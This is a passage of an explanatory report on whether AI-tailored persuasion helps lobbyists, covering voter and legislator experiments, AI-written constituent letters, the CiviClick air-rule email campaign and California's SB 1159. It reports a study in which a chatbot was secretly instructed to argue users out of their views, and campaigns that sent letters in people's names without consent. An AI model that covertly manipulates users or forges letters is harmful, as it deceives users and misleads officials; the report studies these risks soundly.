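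In the last experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A group that wants public support on the day of a vote would need to time its conversations carefully or repeat them, but these experiments did not test repeated conversations.

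### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers had people read or discuss a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it.

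For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

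The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued for. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a broader measure combining three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The gap arose partly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen an issue that could arise naturally in many conversations, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even so, 40% of the people with the covert version never saw basic income mentioned.

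The rarity of the covert argument explains only part of the difference, because even among people who received it, the estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert version typically used 54 words on basic income when the topic came up, compared with 212 in the open version. People also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

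A determined company could push harder than Velez and colleagues did, at a greater risk of exposure. But they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and the effect might have been even smaller on a more familiar issue.

An interest group also has to persuade people to start a conversation about its issue, because it doesn't control the chatbots they already use. If they agree, something like the 21-point shift might follow, but the people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot may also have the firmest views.

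### Who took part

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, mostly from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had little at stake, because they reported their opinions in a survey and did not have to defend a change of mind to colleagues or constituents. The charity experiment also measured what people did, but they could give away at most £1. Legislators vote in public and can lose their seats over a vote, so only experiments on officeholders can show whether the same effects apply to them.

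The experiments also tested a narrower kind of tailoring than lobbyists use. The models adapted their arguments to a person's age, party, personality or existing opinion. A lobbyist might instead find out that a clause would harm a refinery in a member's district and suggest wording to protect it. The member would then have new facts and a different bill to vote on, so the gain of 0.43 points among British adults is a poor guide to how much researching a member's district helps a lobbyist persuade them.

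## Are legislators persuaded in the same way as voters?

Legislators are probably not persuaded in the same way as voters. They respond to some messages, but field experiments suggest that the sender matters more to them than the wording. In Michigan, phone calls from a few dozen constituents raised support for a bill by 11 to 12 percentage points. In two other states, briefings from lobbyists had no detectable effect. No published experiment appears to have given officials AI-tailored arguments and then measured their votes, so any estimate of the effect of tailoring has to combine experiments on officials with experiments on the public.

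### What is different about a legislator

A legislator votes on the record, so opponents and reporters can compare her vote with her earlier statements. Once she has taken a public position, even a message perfectly tailored to her may not change her mind. If party leaders have made a bill a test of loyalty, an argument can convince her without changing her vote. Her staff may also never show her the message.

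Lobbyists also deal with the same legislators repeatedly, so a legislator can punish one who misleads her. Members of the public seldom notice the false claims that persuasive AI models make, but a legislator's aide who caught a false claim might distrust the lobbyist on every later bill. Legislators are more willing to trust a lobbyist with a long record of accuracy, but a model can't create that record for him.

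One reason tailoring could work better on legislators than on voters is that legislators vote on behalf of other people, so a bill's effect on a member's district is a real reason for her to support or oppose it. A lobbyist can also learn far more about a member from her votes and speeches than a campaign can learn about a voter from an online survey. Tailoring probably works best when the bill is obscure, the member has said nothing about it, and the message contains a fact about her district that she did not know.

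### Messages from constituents

In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a law to require every public school to adopt a policy against bullying. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, describes an experiment that he and Rick Cole ran as part of the campaign. They randomly assigned some state legislators to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls and others to no calls. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then connected those who agreed to the legislator's office.

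Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not produce a larger effect. *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the effect was slightly weaker in the 65-call group, though that could be chance. Bergan detected no difference by party, gender or how competitive the district was.

The callers used no sophisticated argument. They were ordinary people who had just heard a brief description of the bill, so legislators were probably responding to the news that some constituents cared. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough to move them. He expects smaller effects on issues that are well publicised and divide the parties.

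Bergan had found an even larger effect in an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, published in 2009. *Writing your representatives* reports that an email campaign that sent about three messages to each legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. Both results were statistically significant, but these experiments are small because a legislature has a limited number of members, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size.

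### District opinion

A lobbyist can also tell a legislator what her constituents think. Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested whether this changes votes during a special session of the New Mexico legislature, held in the summer of 2008 to consider the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

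This was a form of tailoring, since each legislator received different information, but the information's value came from the survey. A language model could have written the summaries in minutes, but without the interviews it would have had nothing reliable to put in them. The information also moved votes towards what each district wanted, so a lobbyist would benefit from sending it only to legislators whose districts agreed with him.

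The comparison would understate the effect if legislators who received the results shared them with colleagues. Coppock concluded in a 2014 reanalysis that they had, and that the true effect was nearly twice as large. He corrected that work in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. He now thinks there is too little evidence to say that the information spread.

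### Getting past the staff

To persuade a member in person, a lobbyist first needs a meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested what helps to get one. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the schedulers of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet signed on as cosponsors.

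Every request came from the same group and concerned the same bill, and everyone who wanted to attend was a campaign donor. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices described these people as "active political donors", and the other emails described them as "concerned constituents". The donor emails did not specify whether they had given to that office's member.

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
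|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| More junior staff | 37.8% | 29.7% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Offices were about equally likely to offer some kind of meeting whether the group was described as donors or as constituents. Describing people as donors mainly changed the seniority of the person they met. A member or chief of staff met the donor group in 8 of 64 offices (12.5%) and the constituent group in 3 of 127 (2.4%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but with so few meetings its exact size is uncertain.

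Kalla and Broockman did not show that better access wins votes, because the House never voted on the bill. Only nine members cosponsored it during the study, and the share who did was the same in both groups.

Staff also read much of the mail. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) could not tell whether legislators or their aides opened the emails in their experiment, which is the most direct test of tailored messages to legislators. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* describes the experiment, in which they emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment. They randomly assigned each state to one of three versions, and every email used the legislator's name and title. The table shows how many recipients opened the first of two emails.

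| Evidence in the email | Opened it |
|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% |
| Figures for the legislator's own state | 14.8% |
| State figures, plus what maltreatment costs that state's public services | 22.8% |

State figures on their own did worse than national ones. Adding the cost to the state raised the share who opened the email, but not the share who clicked through to the policy briefing or asked to consult a researcher. Everyone in a state received the same version, so the study was effectively comparing groups of about 17 states. When Purtle and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for this, the differences were no longer significant.

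A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) distinguishes these two steps for chatbots. If 20% of offices open an email and it persuades 10% of those, it persuades 2% of the offices that receive it. Tailoring the subject line could get more offices to open the email without making its argument more convincing. The result for costs looks like a gain in readers rather than in persuasion, if it was a gain at all.

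Staff may become stricter as messages become easier to send. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that floods of form letters have already led offices to judge a message by how much they trust its source, because they can no longer learn much from the effort of sending one. Some legislators also use AI themselves. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Policymakers’ Adoption of AI* (Crowley, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 45 state legislators about their use of such tools, which found both interest in getting information faster and worries about reliability. If an aide asks a model to cut a memo to three lines, the summary will keep the main facts but lose most of the careful phrasing.

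### Research evidence and existing beliefs

Political leaders can also change policy when they learn about research. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association, at its 2016 convention for mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session about studies of a cheap policy, mailing taxpayers reminders to pay. About 38% of those invited came.

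Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality used such letters. In the comparison group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Since only 38% of invited mayors attended, the average effect of an invitation was about 4 points.

These conditions were unusually favourable. A mayor can adopt reminder letters without winning a vote in a legislature, the letters are cheap, and no party had campaigned against them. The mayors also heard about the research from an association they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

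On more divisive questions, politicians may interpret the same figures according to what they already believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to judge which of two service providers had performed better from simple figures on users' satisfaction. The politicians made more mistakes when the right answer conflicted with their views on public and private provision. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of those views.

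Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials in Brazil, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would help local children, then showed some of them the result of a study. On average, officials moved their estimates towards the study's finding, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. The researchers found little sign that officials favoured results that supported their original view or accepted good news more readily than bad, but the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a modest bias.

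The two results are compatible if politicians protect their beliefs mainly on questions that define their political side. Private provision of public services is such a question in Denmark, but early childhood programmes may not be one in Brazil. The email experiment loosely fits this explanation, because the version with economic costs attracted more Democrats but not more Republicans, even though Republican legislators in an earlier survey had been especially likely to call economic evidence and local data important. Tailoring messages to what legislators say they value could therefore be a poor strategy for a lobbyist.

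### Briefings from lobbyists

*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) came closest to testing ordinary lobbying. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists who had good relationships in the legislatures involved and were working on real bills.

The first took place in 2016 in a southern state and covered 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed some legislators in person on four randomly chosen bills each. An aide to the veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information. The researchers then recorded who cosponsored the bills.

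By chance, the aide was assigned more briefings on two popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the aide raised support by 4.0 points and the veteran lowered it by 1.2. The raw differences were larger. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills on which the aide was assigned to brief them, compared with 16.3% of bills in the comparison group and 13.5% of those assigned to the veteran.

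Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trusted the aide more. They may be right, especially since the same aide raised cosponsorship by about 5 points in an earlier experiment. But in this experiment, the aide's true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a 2-point fall to a 10-point rise, so the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

The other three experiments took place in a northern state and covered about 200 legislators each. In two of them, a college's lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet in support of two education programmes, and also sent a randomly chosen group a one-page research report. Legislators who were sent the report were no more likely to tweet support. In 2016 they did so 1.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for those not sent it, and in 2017 the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed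 only some of the legislators, and nobody in either group tweeted.

These results do not show that lobbying is useless, because they concern information about bills that were already largely written. Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when allies are drafting and amending the text. A report might also have appealed to some legislators and put others off. If it won over 5 members in 100 and lost 5 others, the average effect would be zero, but a lobbyist who knew which members to leave alone could gain 5. This is probably the best argument for tailoring that is consistent with the null results, but it requires the lobbyist to predict each member's reaction correctly.

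### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Who delivered the message | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan, New Hampshire | Members of the public, by email | Vote on a bill | +20 points |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | Constituents, by phone | Vote on a bill | +11 to 12 points |
| Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | Researchers with a district survey | Vote matching district opinion | Much more likely |
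| Kalla and Broockman, US House | Campaign group, by email | Meeting with member or chief of staff | 12.5% for donors, 2.4% for constituents |
| Hjort and colleagues, Brazil | Municipal association, in person | Policy in use | +10 points for those who attended |
| Camp and colleagues, southern state | Advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points, could be chance |
| Camp and colleagues, northern state | Lobbyists, by email and post | Supportive tweet | −1.4 to 0 points, could be chance |

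In these results, legislators' votes were easier to change than their tweets, even though more depends on a vote. This may be because a legislator has to decide how to vote but can ignore a request to tweet. If she is unsure about an obscure bill when it comes to a vote, a few phone calls may decide her position, though the same calls might not have persuaded her to volunteer support a month earlier.

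How well known the issue was only partly explains the difference in results. The bullying bill received little publicity, which probably made votes on it easier to change. But nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the southern state's veterans' bills either, and the advocate's briefings still had no detectable effect.

These results best fit the explanation that the messenger matters. Constituents and a trusted association changed what officials did, while lobbyists with an interest in the outcome did not. Camp and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Yan (2020), who found that a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, while calls from constituents may have helped. They also cite Grose and colleagues (2022), who had lobbyists approach legislators' aides. Lobbying an aide over dinner raised the legislators' public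 support for a budget item by 12 points, but lobbying in the capitol building did not work.

These experiments differ in so many ways that the effects attributed to the messenger may have other causes. Still, none of them found that better wording changed a vote.

### How much might AI tailoring add?

In the closest experiment with AI-written text, researchers in 2020 sent over 7,000 state legislators emails written by people or by GPT-3. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they measured how often legislators replied, but reply rates are weak evidence of how legislators vote.

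A rough estimate needs two numbers. The first is how much a competent general message moves legislators. Camp and colleagues' best guess for a lobbyist's briefing is zero, but their results are compatible with a gain of up to about 3 points. The Michigan estimate for constituents contacting legislators about a little-known bill is about 12 points.

The second number is how much tailoring adds to that effect. In the largest study of the British public, AI models were about 5% more persuasive when given personal information. Researching a member's district might add much more than knowing a voter's age, so a generous upper figure is ten times that, or 50%.

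| Message | Effect of a general version | Gain if tailoring adds 5% | Gain if tailoring adds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist's briefing, at the top of its plausible range | 3 points | 0.15 points | 1.5 points |
| Constituents' calls on a little-known bill | 12 points | 0.6 points | 6 points |

AI tailoring of a lobbyist's memo would therefore raise the chance of winning a member's vote by between zero and about 1.5 percentage points. Tailoring the memo for 20 members who were open to persuasion would win at most 0.3 extra votes per bill on average, or about one vote for every three bills. The 6-point figure is an upper limit for the most favourable case, in which trusted constituents deliver the message and the parties have not taken sides. On a famous bill that divides the parties, the gain is probably close to zero. A small average gain can still matter to a lobbyist when leaders can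 lose only one member and still win the vote.

These figures assume that cosponsorship and tweets are a fair guide to votes, and that tailoring increases a message's effect by a similar proportion in officials and in the public. The second assumption is shaky even among the public. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to an AI model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no sign that the models' effects on attitudes went together with their effects on actions.

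The estimate also assumes that the general message does not drive away as many members as it attracts. If it does, choosing the right recipients could be worth more than 1.5 points. The estimate covers only the wording and choice of arguments, not changes to the bill, which could easily matter more.

Measuring a gain this small would be difficult. If legislators were equally likely to vote yes or no, researchers would need about 8,500 in each of two groups to get a margin of error of 1.5 points, and the United States has only 7,383 state legislators. Researchers could get a more precise estimate by following the same legislators across many bills and using past votes to predict how each would have voted without the message.

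## What happens when AI produces the letters from constituents?

Legislators seem to respond more to constituents than to lobbyists, so an interest group gains if its message comes from constituents. A language model can write thousands of different letters in constituents' names at almost no cost. In 2020 state legislators replied to a model's letters nearly as often as to letters students had written. In 2025 a paid campaign sent more than 20,000 emails to an air-quality agency in California, and some of the people named as senders said they knew nothing about the emails. California has since banned the use of AI to impersonate members of the public, but officials still can't reliably tell from a letter's text who wrote it or whether the named sender agreed to it.

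### Why officials count letters

An official can learn from a letter what a constituent thinks and that the constituent cared enough to spend time writing. A survey measures opinion more accurately, but answering one takes little effort. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University argue in a Brookings article that mail has long been a strong signal of how much an issue matters to people because writing takes effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, worries about losing that signal. He asked in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* how he could know what matters to the public once AI cuts that effort to zero.

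Suppose an office deals with 100 bills a year. Angry constituents send it 200 letters about each of two bills, and hardly anyone writes about the rest, so 200 letters are a reliable sign of anger. Now suppose campaigns can produce 200 letters cheaply and do so for each of ten other bills. The office then receives 200 letters about each of twelve bills, but constituents are angry about only two, so 200 letters now indicate real anger one time in six.

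Offices used to have some protection against mass campaigns because the messages repeated, but a language model can word each one differently. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, received about 22 million comments on its plan to change the rules on how internet providers treat traffic. Kreps and Kriner report that only 6% were unique and that seven texts made up 38%. One college student used a script to submit about seven million. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that investigators later found around 18 million of the comments were fake. New York's attorney general fined companies that had impersonated millions of people.

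Federal law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments on a proposed rule but not how many they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). A thousand copies of one argument should therefore count as one argument. Legislators and elected board members, however, have good reason to care about the number of letters, because each may represent a voter.

### Who wrote the letter, and who agreed to it

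Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to help her explain how a new fee would affect her, then checks the letter and sends it. The opinion and the decision to write are hers, even if the letter took her less time than it once would have. An official who ignored it because she used a chatbot would be ignoring a constituent.

A campaign may instead write the letter and ask a constituent to approve it. If she reads it and agrees, the letter is still evidence of her opinion, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly she holds it. The Michigan callers who helped win votes for the bullying bill were also responding to a campaign, though each had to speak to the legislator's office.

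A letter that a campaign sends in a constituent's name without her knowledge is forged, whether a language model, a template or a person wrote it, and it is no evidence of her opinion. Sending such letters is a form of astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. A campaign can also astroturf with real people's consent if it hides its role in organising them.

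Even genuine letters can burden officials. In Britain, a service called Objector looks through planning applications for grounds to object and writes letters and speeches for residents. Its founders, a couple in Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing one application, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The service gives other residents arguments they might otherwise have needed a planning consultant to find, but planning officers still have to check each argument.

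### The 2020 experiment

Kreps and Kriner wanted to know whether legislators' offices would notice letters written by a model. They asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on those letters. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's.

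Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to letters written by people, or one fewer reply for every 50 emails. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. On education, GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

Some of GPT-3's mistakes were obvious. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". Kreps and Kriner advised offices to look for such contradictions and for letters that mentioned nothing specific to the district. Current models make far fewer of these mistakes, and a campaign that knows a resident's address can easily add local detail.

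A reply shows that an office thought the email was worth answering, but staff may answer to be safe even when they doubt that a constituent wrote it. A reply also does not show whether the legislator changed her mind. The students who wrote the other emails were only pretending to be constituents, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could imitate their emails rather than those of real constituents.

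The study is also open to an ethical objection, because Kreps and Kriner deceived thousands of offices that had not agreed to take part and used staff time meant for real constituents. If each email took two minutes to handle, the total would be about 1,080 hours. In the study's defence, warning the offices would have changed how they behaved, and each received only four or five emails. Earlier researchers had also written to legislators under invented names, to test for racial and religious discrimination. The result was a useful early warning in 2020, but a repeat would be harder to justify now that few people doubt a model can write a convincing letter.

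### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed two rules to reduce smog from gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to meet rising targets for sales of electric models, from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and pay a fee on gas ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

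More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote, while most items on the agency's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 on 6 June 2025.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the letter-writing company CiviClick. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid for the campaign.

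Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their work in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections. Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters" quickly. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted over half a million people from its own database and sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, the campaign ran a second round.

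By those figures, at most about 4% of the people CiviClick contacted sent a message, and the share is lower if some wrote in both rounds. A persistent campaign might achieve that response rate honestly, so the volume alone does not show that anyone forged letters.

Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes other reasons the agency's staff were suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address, though that could also happen if the platform sends mail on its users' behalf.

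Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules later reached four more people, who also denied writing letters.

These denials are good evidence that something went wrong with some of the letters, but very weak evidence of how many. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of the senders, the share who knew nothing of their letters could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, because people alarmed to learn of a letter in their name have more reason to reply. Some people may also have forgotten clicking a button months earlier.

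### What CiviClick denies

Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign. The company also denies sending any email without consent. It does sell AI tools. QOSHE reports that CiviClick's platform can ask a person how an issue affects her, for example what a tax rise would do to her budget, and turn the answers into an email. Futurism reports that the company also advertises an automatic message generator that randomises the text.

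Those features show only what CiviClick could have used. The Los Angeles Times acknowledged that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, but Government Technology reprinted its investigation under a more confident headline, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Local governments lobbying for California's new law went further. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), they said that a consultant had "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails" and that "many" people had denied knowledge of them, though the agency had heard from only three such people.

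### Did the emails change the vote?

The emails may have influenced the board's vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly did, and Klink said that CiviClick's work made "the ultimate difference", though he sells such campaigns and had an interest in saying so. Evan George of the University of California, Los Angeles, who watched the meeting online, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One member who voted no said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

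But members had other reasons to vote no. In the weeks before the vote, the region's top federal prosecutor warned that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, the opponents included almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of them objected to the cost. The board members who spoke of worried citizens could have been thinking of these people or of the emails.

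A small influence could have mattered, because the vote would have tied 6–6 if one member had switched. But neither the Los Angeles Times nor Takemura reports evidence of how any member would have voted without the emails, such as a private count from before they arrived, so their accounts don't show that the emails were decisive.

Twenty-two state and local officials later asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in spring 2026. Only prosecutors or a court could easily compel CiviClick to produce its records of what each person had agreed to. Those records would settle far more than further calls to the senders.

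### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The officials' letter also covered a campaign aimed at the San Francisco Bay Area's air-quality agency. The Common Sense Coalition, a group backed by a business association whose members include Chevron, used the platform Speak4 to email board members. The Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of them, or about 12%, were sent without the named person's consent. The Sierra Club campaigned on the other side, but the Chronicle's count is firmer evidence than the five replies in Los Angeles. Speak4 advertises AI features, but it is unclear whether anyone used them to write these emails.

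In North Carolina, a similar campaign seems to have backfired. In July 2025, Forsyth County's seven commissioners received 1,000 to 1,500 nearly identical emails supporting the expansion of a gas pipeline owned by the company Williams. Don Martin, the board's Republican chair, said that when he wrote back to some of the senders, "they didn't know who Transco [the pipeline] was". *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that the commissioners then voted unanimously to raise safety and environmental concerns about the project. Another commissioner, Dan Besse, said the emails had not caused that result but had not helped.

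The dispute was about what counts as consent. Williams said residents had completed the steps and sent the messages themselves. But when Besse asked Williams's representative whether they had agreed to this particular message, he answered that people opt in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". Ticking a box in favour of reliable energy is not the same as telling a commissioner that you want 24 miles of new pipe. If campaigns can treat that tick as permission, a language model makes the permission much more useful to them, because it can write a new letter in the resident's name for every later project.

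CiviClick had also delivered these emails. Clevinger told Soraghan that his company "does not run campaigns for anyone" and was only a conduit. That is hard to reconcile with the California article, in which he described months of planning, targeting and "aggressive omni-channel outreach".

### California's SB 1159

Cabaldon responded to the California cases with a bill, SB 1159. It passed its final votes 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) has the full text.

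The law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in seven state laws on matters such as public records, open meetings, new regulations and environmental reviews. An agency can therefore disregard comments or records requests that a program files on its own account. The Assembly committee that studied the bill said no agency had been treating AI systems as people, so it was "not entirely clear" what effect this part would have.

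People may still use AI for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". An agency therefore can't discard a resident's letter merely because a chatbot helped her write it. The committee added this exception partly to protect people with disabilities who rely on these tools.

SB 1159 also forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. This provision bears most directly on forged letters, but it has several gaps:

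- It applies only to forgery with AI. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used none, the provision would not have covered the Los Angeles emails even if some were forged, though other laws against impersonation might.
- It sets no penalty of its own.
- It does not define "governmental agency", so it is unclear whether it protects a state legislator's inbox.
- It does not stop a campaign from writing 20,000 letters for 20,000 people who agree to send them, because one letter each is ordinary participation.

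Agencies may check for AI with the detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, that law covers audio, images and video. It does not list text, and nearly all letters are text. Each company's tool also detects only material from that company's systems.

A good text detector would not solve the problem either. Kreps and Kriner cited detectors that were right almost 90% of the time. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails, and a campaign forged 100 of them with AI while residents typed the other 900 themselves. A detector that is right 90% of the time about each kind would flag 90 forged emails and 90 genuine ones, so half of the flagged emails would be from real constituents. It would also flag most emails from residents who had used a chatbot to tidy their English. No detector can establish whether the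 person named at the bottom of a letter agreed to it.

The bill's two organised opponents, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, feared what officials might do to find out whether a commenter was human. Californians may comment at local meetings without giving their real names, and officials might have to question them to check. The First Amendment Coalition also worried that an agency could avoid an unwelcome records request by declaring that an AI had sent it.

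### How offices cope

Offices can check the sender, the text or the pattern of the whole batch, and each check costs genuine writers something.

| Check | What it can catch | What gets through | Cost to genuine writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a postcode | People from outside the district | Forgeries that use a real resident's details | Small |
| Emailing a link to confirm | Forgeries that use the resident's own email address | Forgeries that use an address the campaign controls | An extra step, which some people will miss |
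| A portal that verifies identity | Most forgeries | Campaign letters that people agreed to send | Loss of privacy, and difficulty for people without documents or internet access |
| Software that detects AI text | Some forgeries written with AI | Forgeries from templates or people | False accusations |
| Phoning a random sample | The approximate share of forgeries | Individual forgeries outside the sample | A phone call |

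The Los Angeles agency first identified suspicious messages by their language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to an email. It is now considering a secure portal and a system to verify that every sender is human. Federal agencies have no duty to check commenters' identities, according to O'Reilly. In 2024, the US House passed a bill that would have required them to verify that a real person had submitted each electronic comment.

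Stricter checks could shut out the people whom online comments were meant to help. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that moving comments online had brought in carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. She prefers light checks such as postcodes, because people who fear a data leak may decide not to comment. But a postcode check does little to stop professional forgers, because a campaign with a database of names and addresses can easily pass it.

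Phoning a sample is the best way to estimate how much of a large batch is genuine, but it only works if people answer. Only 3% of the people the Los Angeles agency contacted replied, so it would have had to contact about 3,400 to hear from 100. A prompt phone call would probably get more replies than a message that arrives weeks later and looks like a scam.

Patterns across a batch of responses can reveal forgeries that look harmless one at a time. In 2023 the British government consulted the public on plans to restrict disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a report on a University of Edinburgh study of this consultation. The health department judged 76% of the responses fraudulent. Almost all of these opposed the restrictions, and the senders gave the same account of how they had heard about the consultation.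 Among the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%. The bots mostly answered multiple-choice questions, so this campaign hardly needed a language model. Its uniform answers also made it easier to detect than thousands of varied letters would be.

Some agencies also use AI to read the mail. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to classify comments as supporting or opposing a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and tone. These tools can help staff find a new argument among thousands of repetitions. But federal agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software classified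 a comment as it did. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that biased systems could reduce the influence of particular communities. A sorting tool also cannot recognise forgery from the arguments alone, so an office that sorts its mail before checking the senders may summarise opinions that nobody holds.

Legislators can also rely less on mail. Kreps and Kriner recommend district polls and more town meetings, and the New Mexico experiment suggests that legislators act on survey results. But a poll covers only the questions someone thought to ask. If an error in a new law stops a resident's benefit payments, she still has to write to her legislator, and her letter now arrives among many that look like it.

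## What does the law require when the target is an official?

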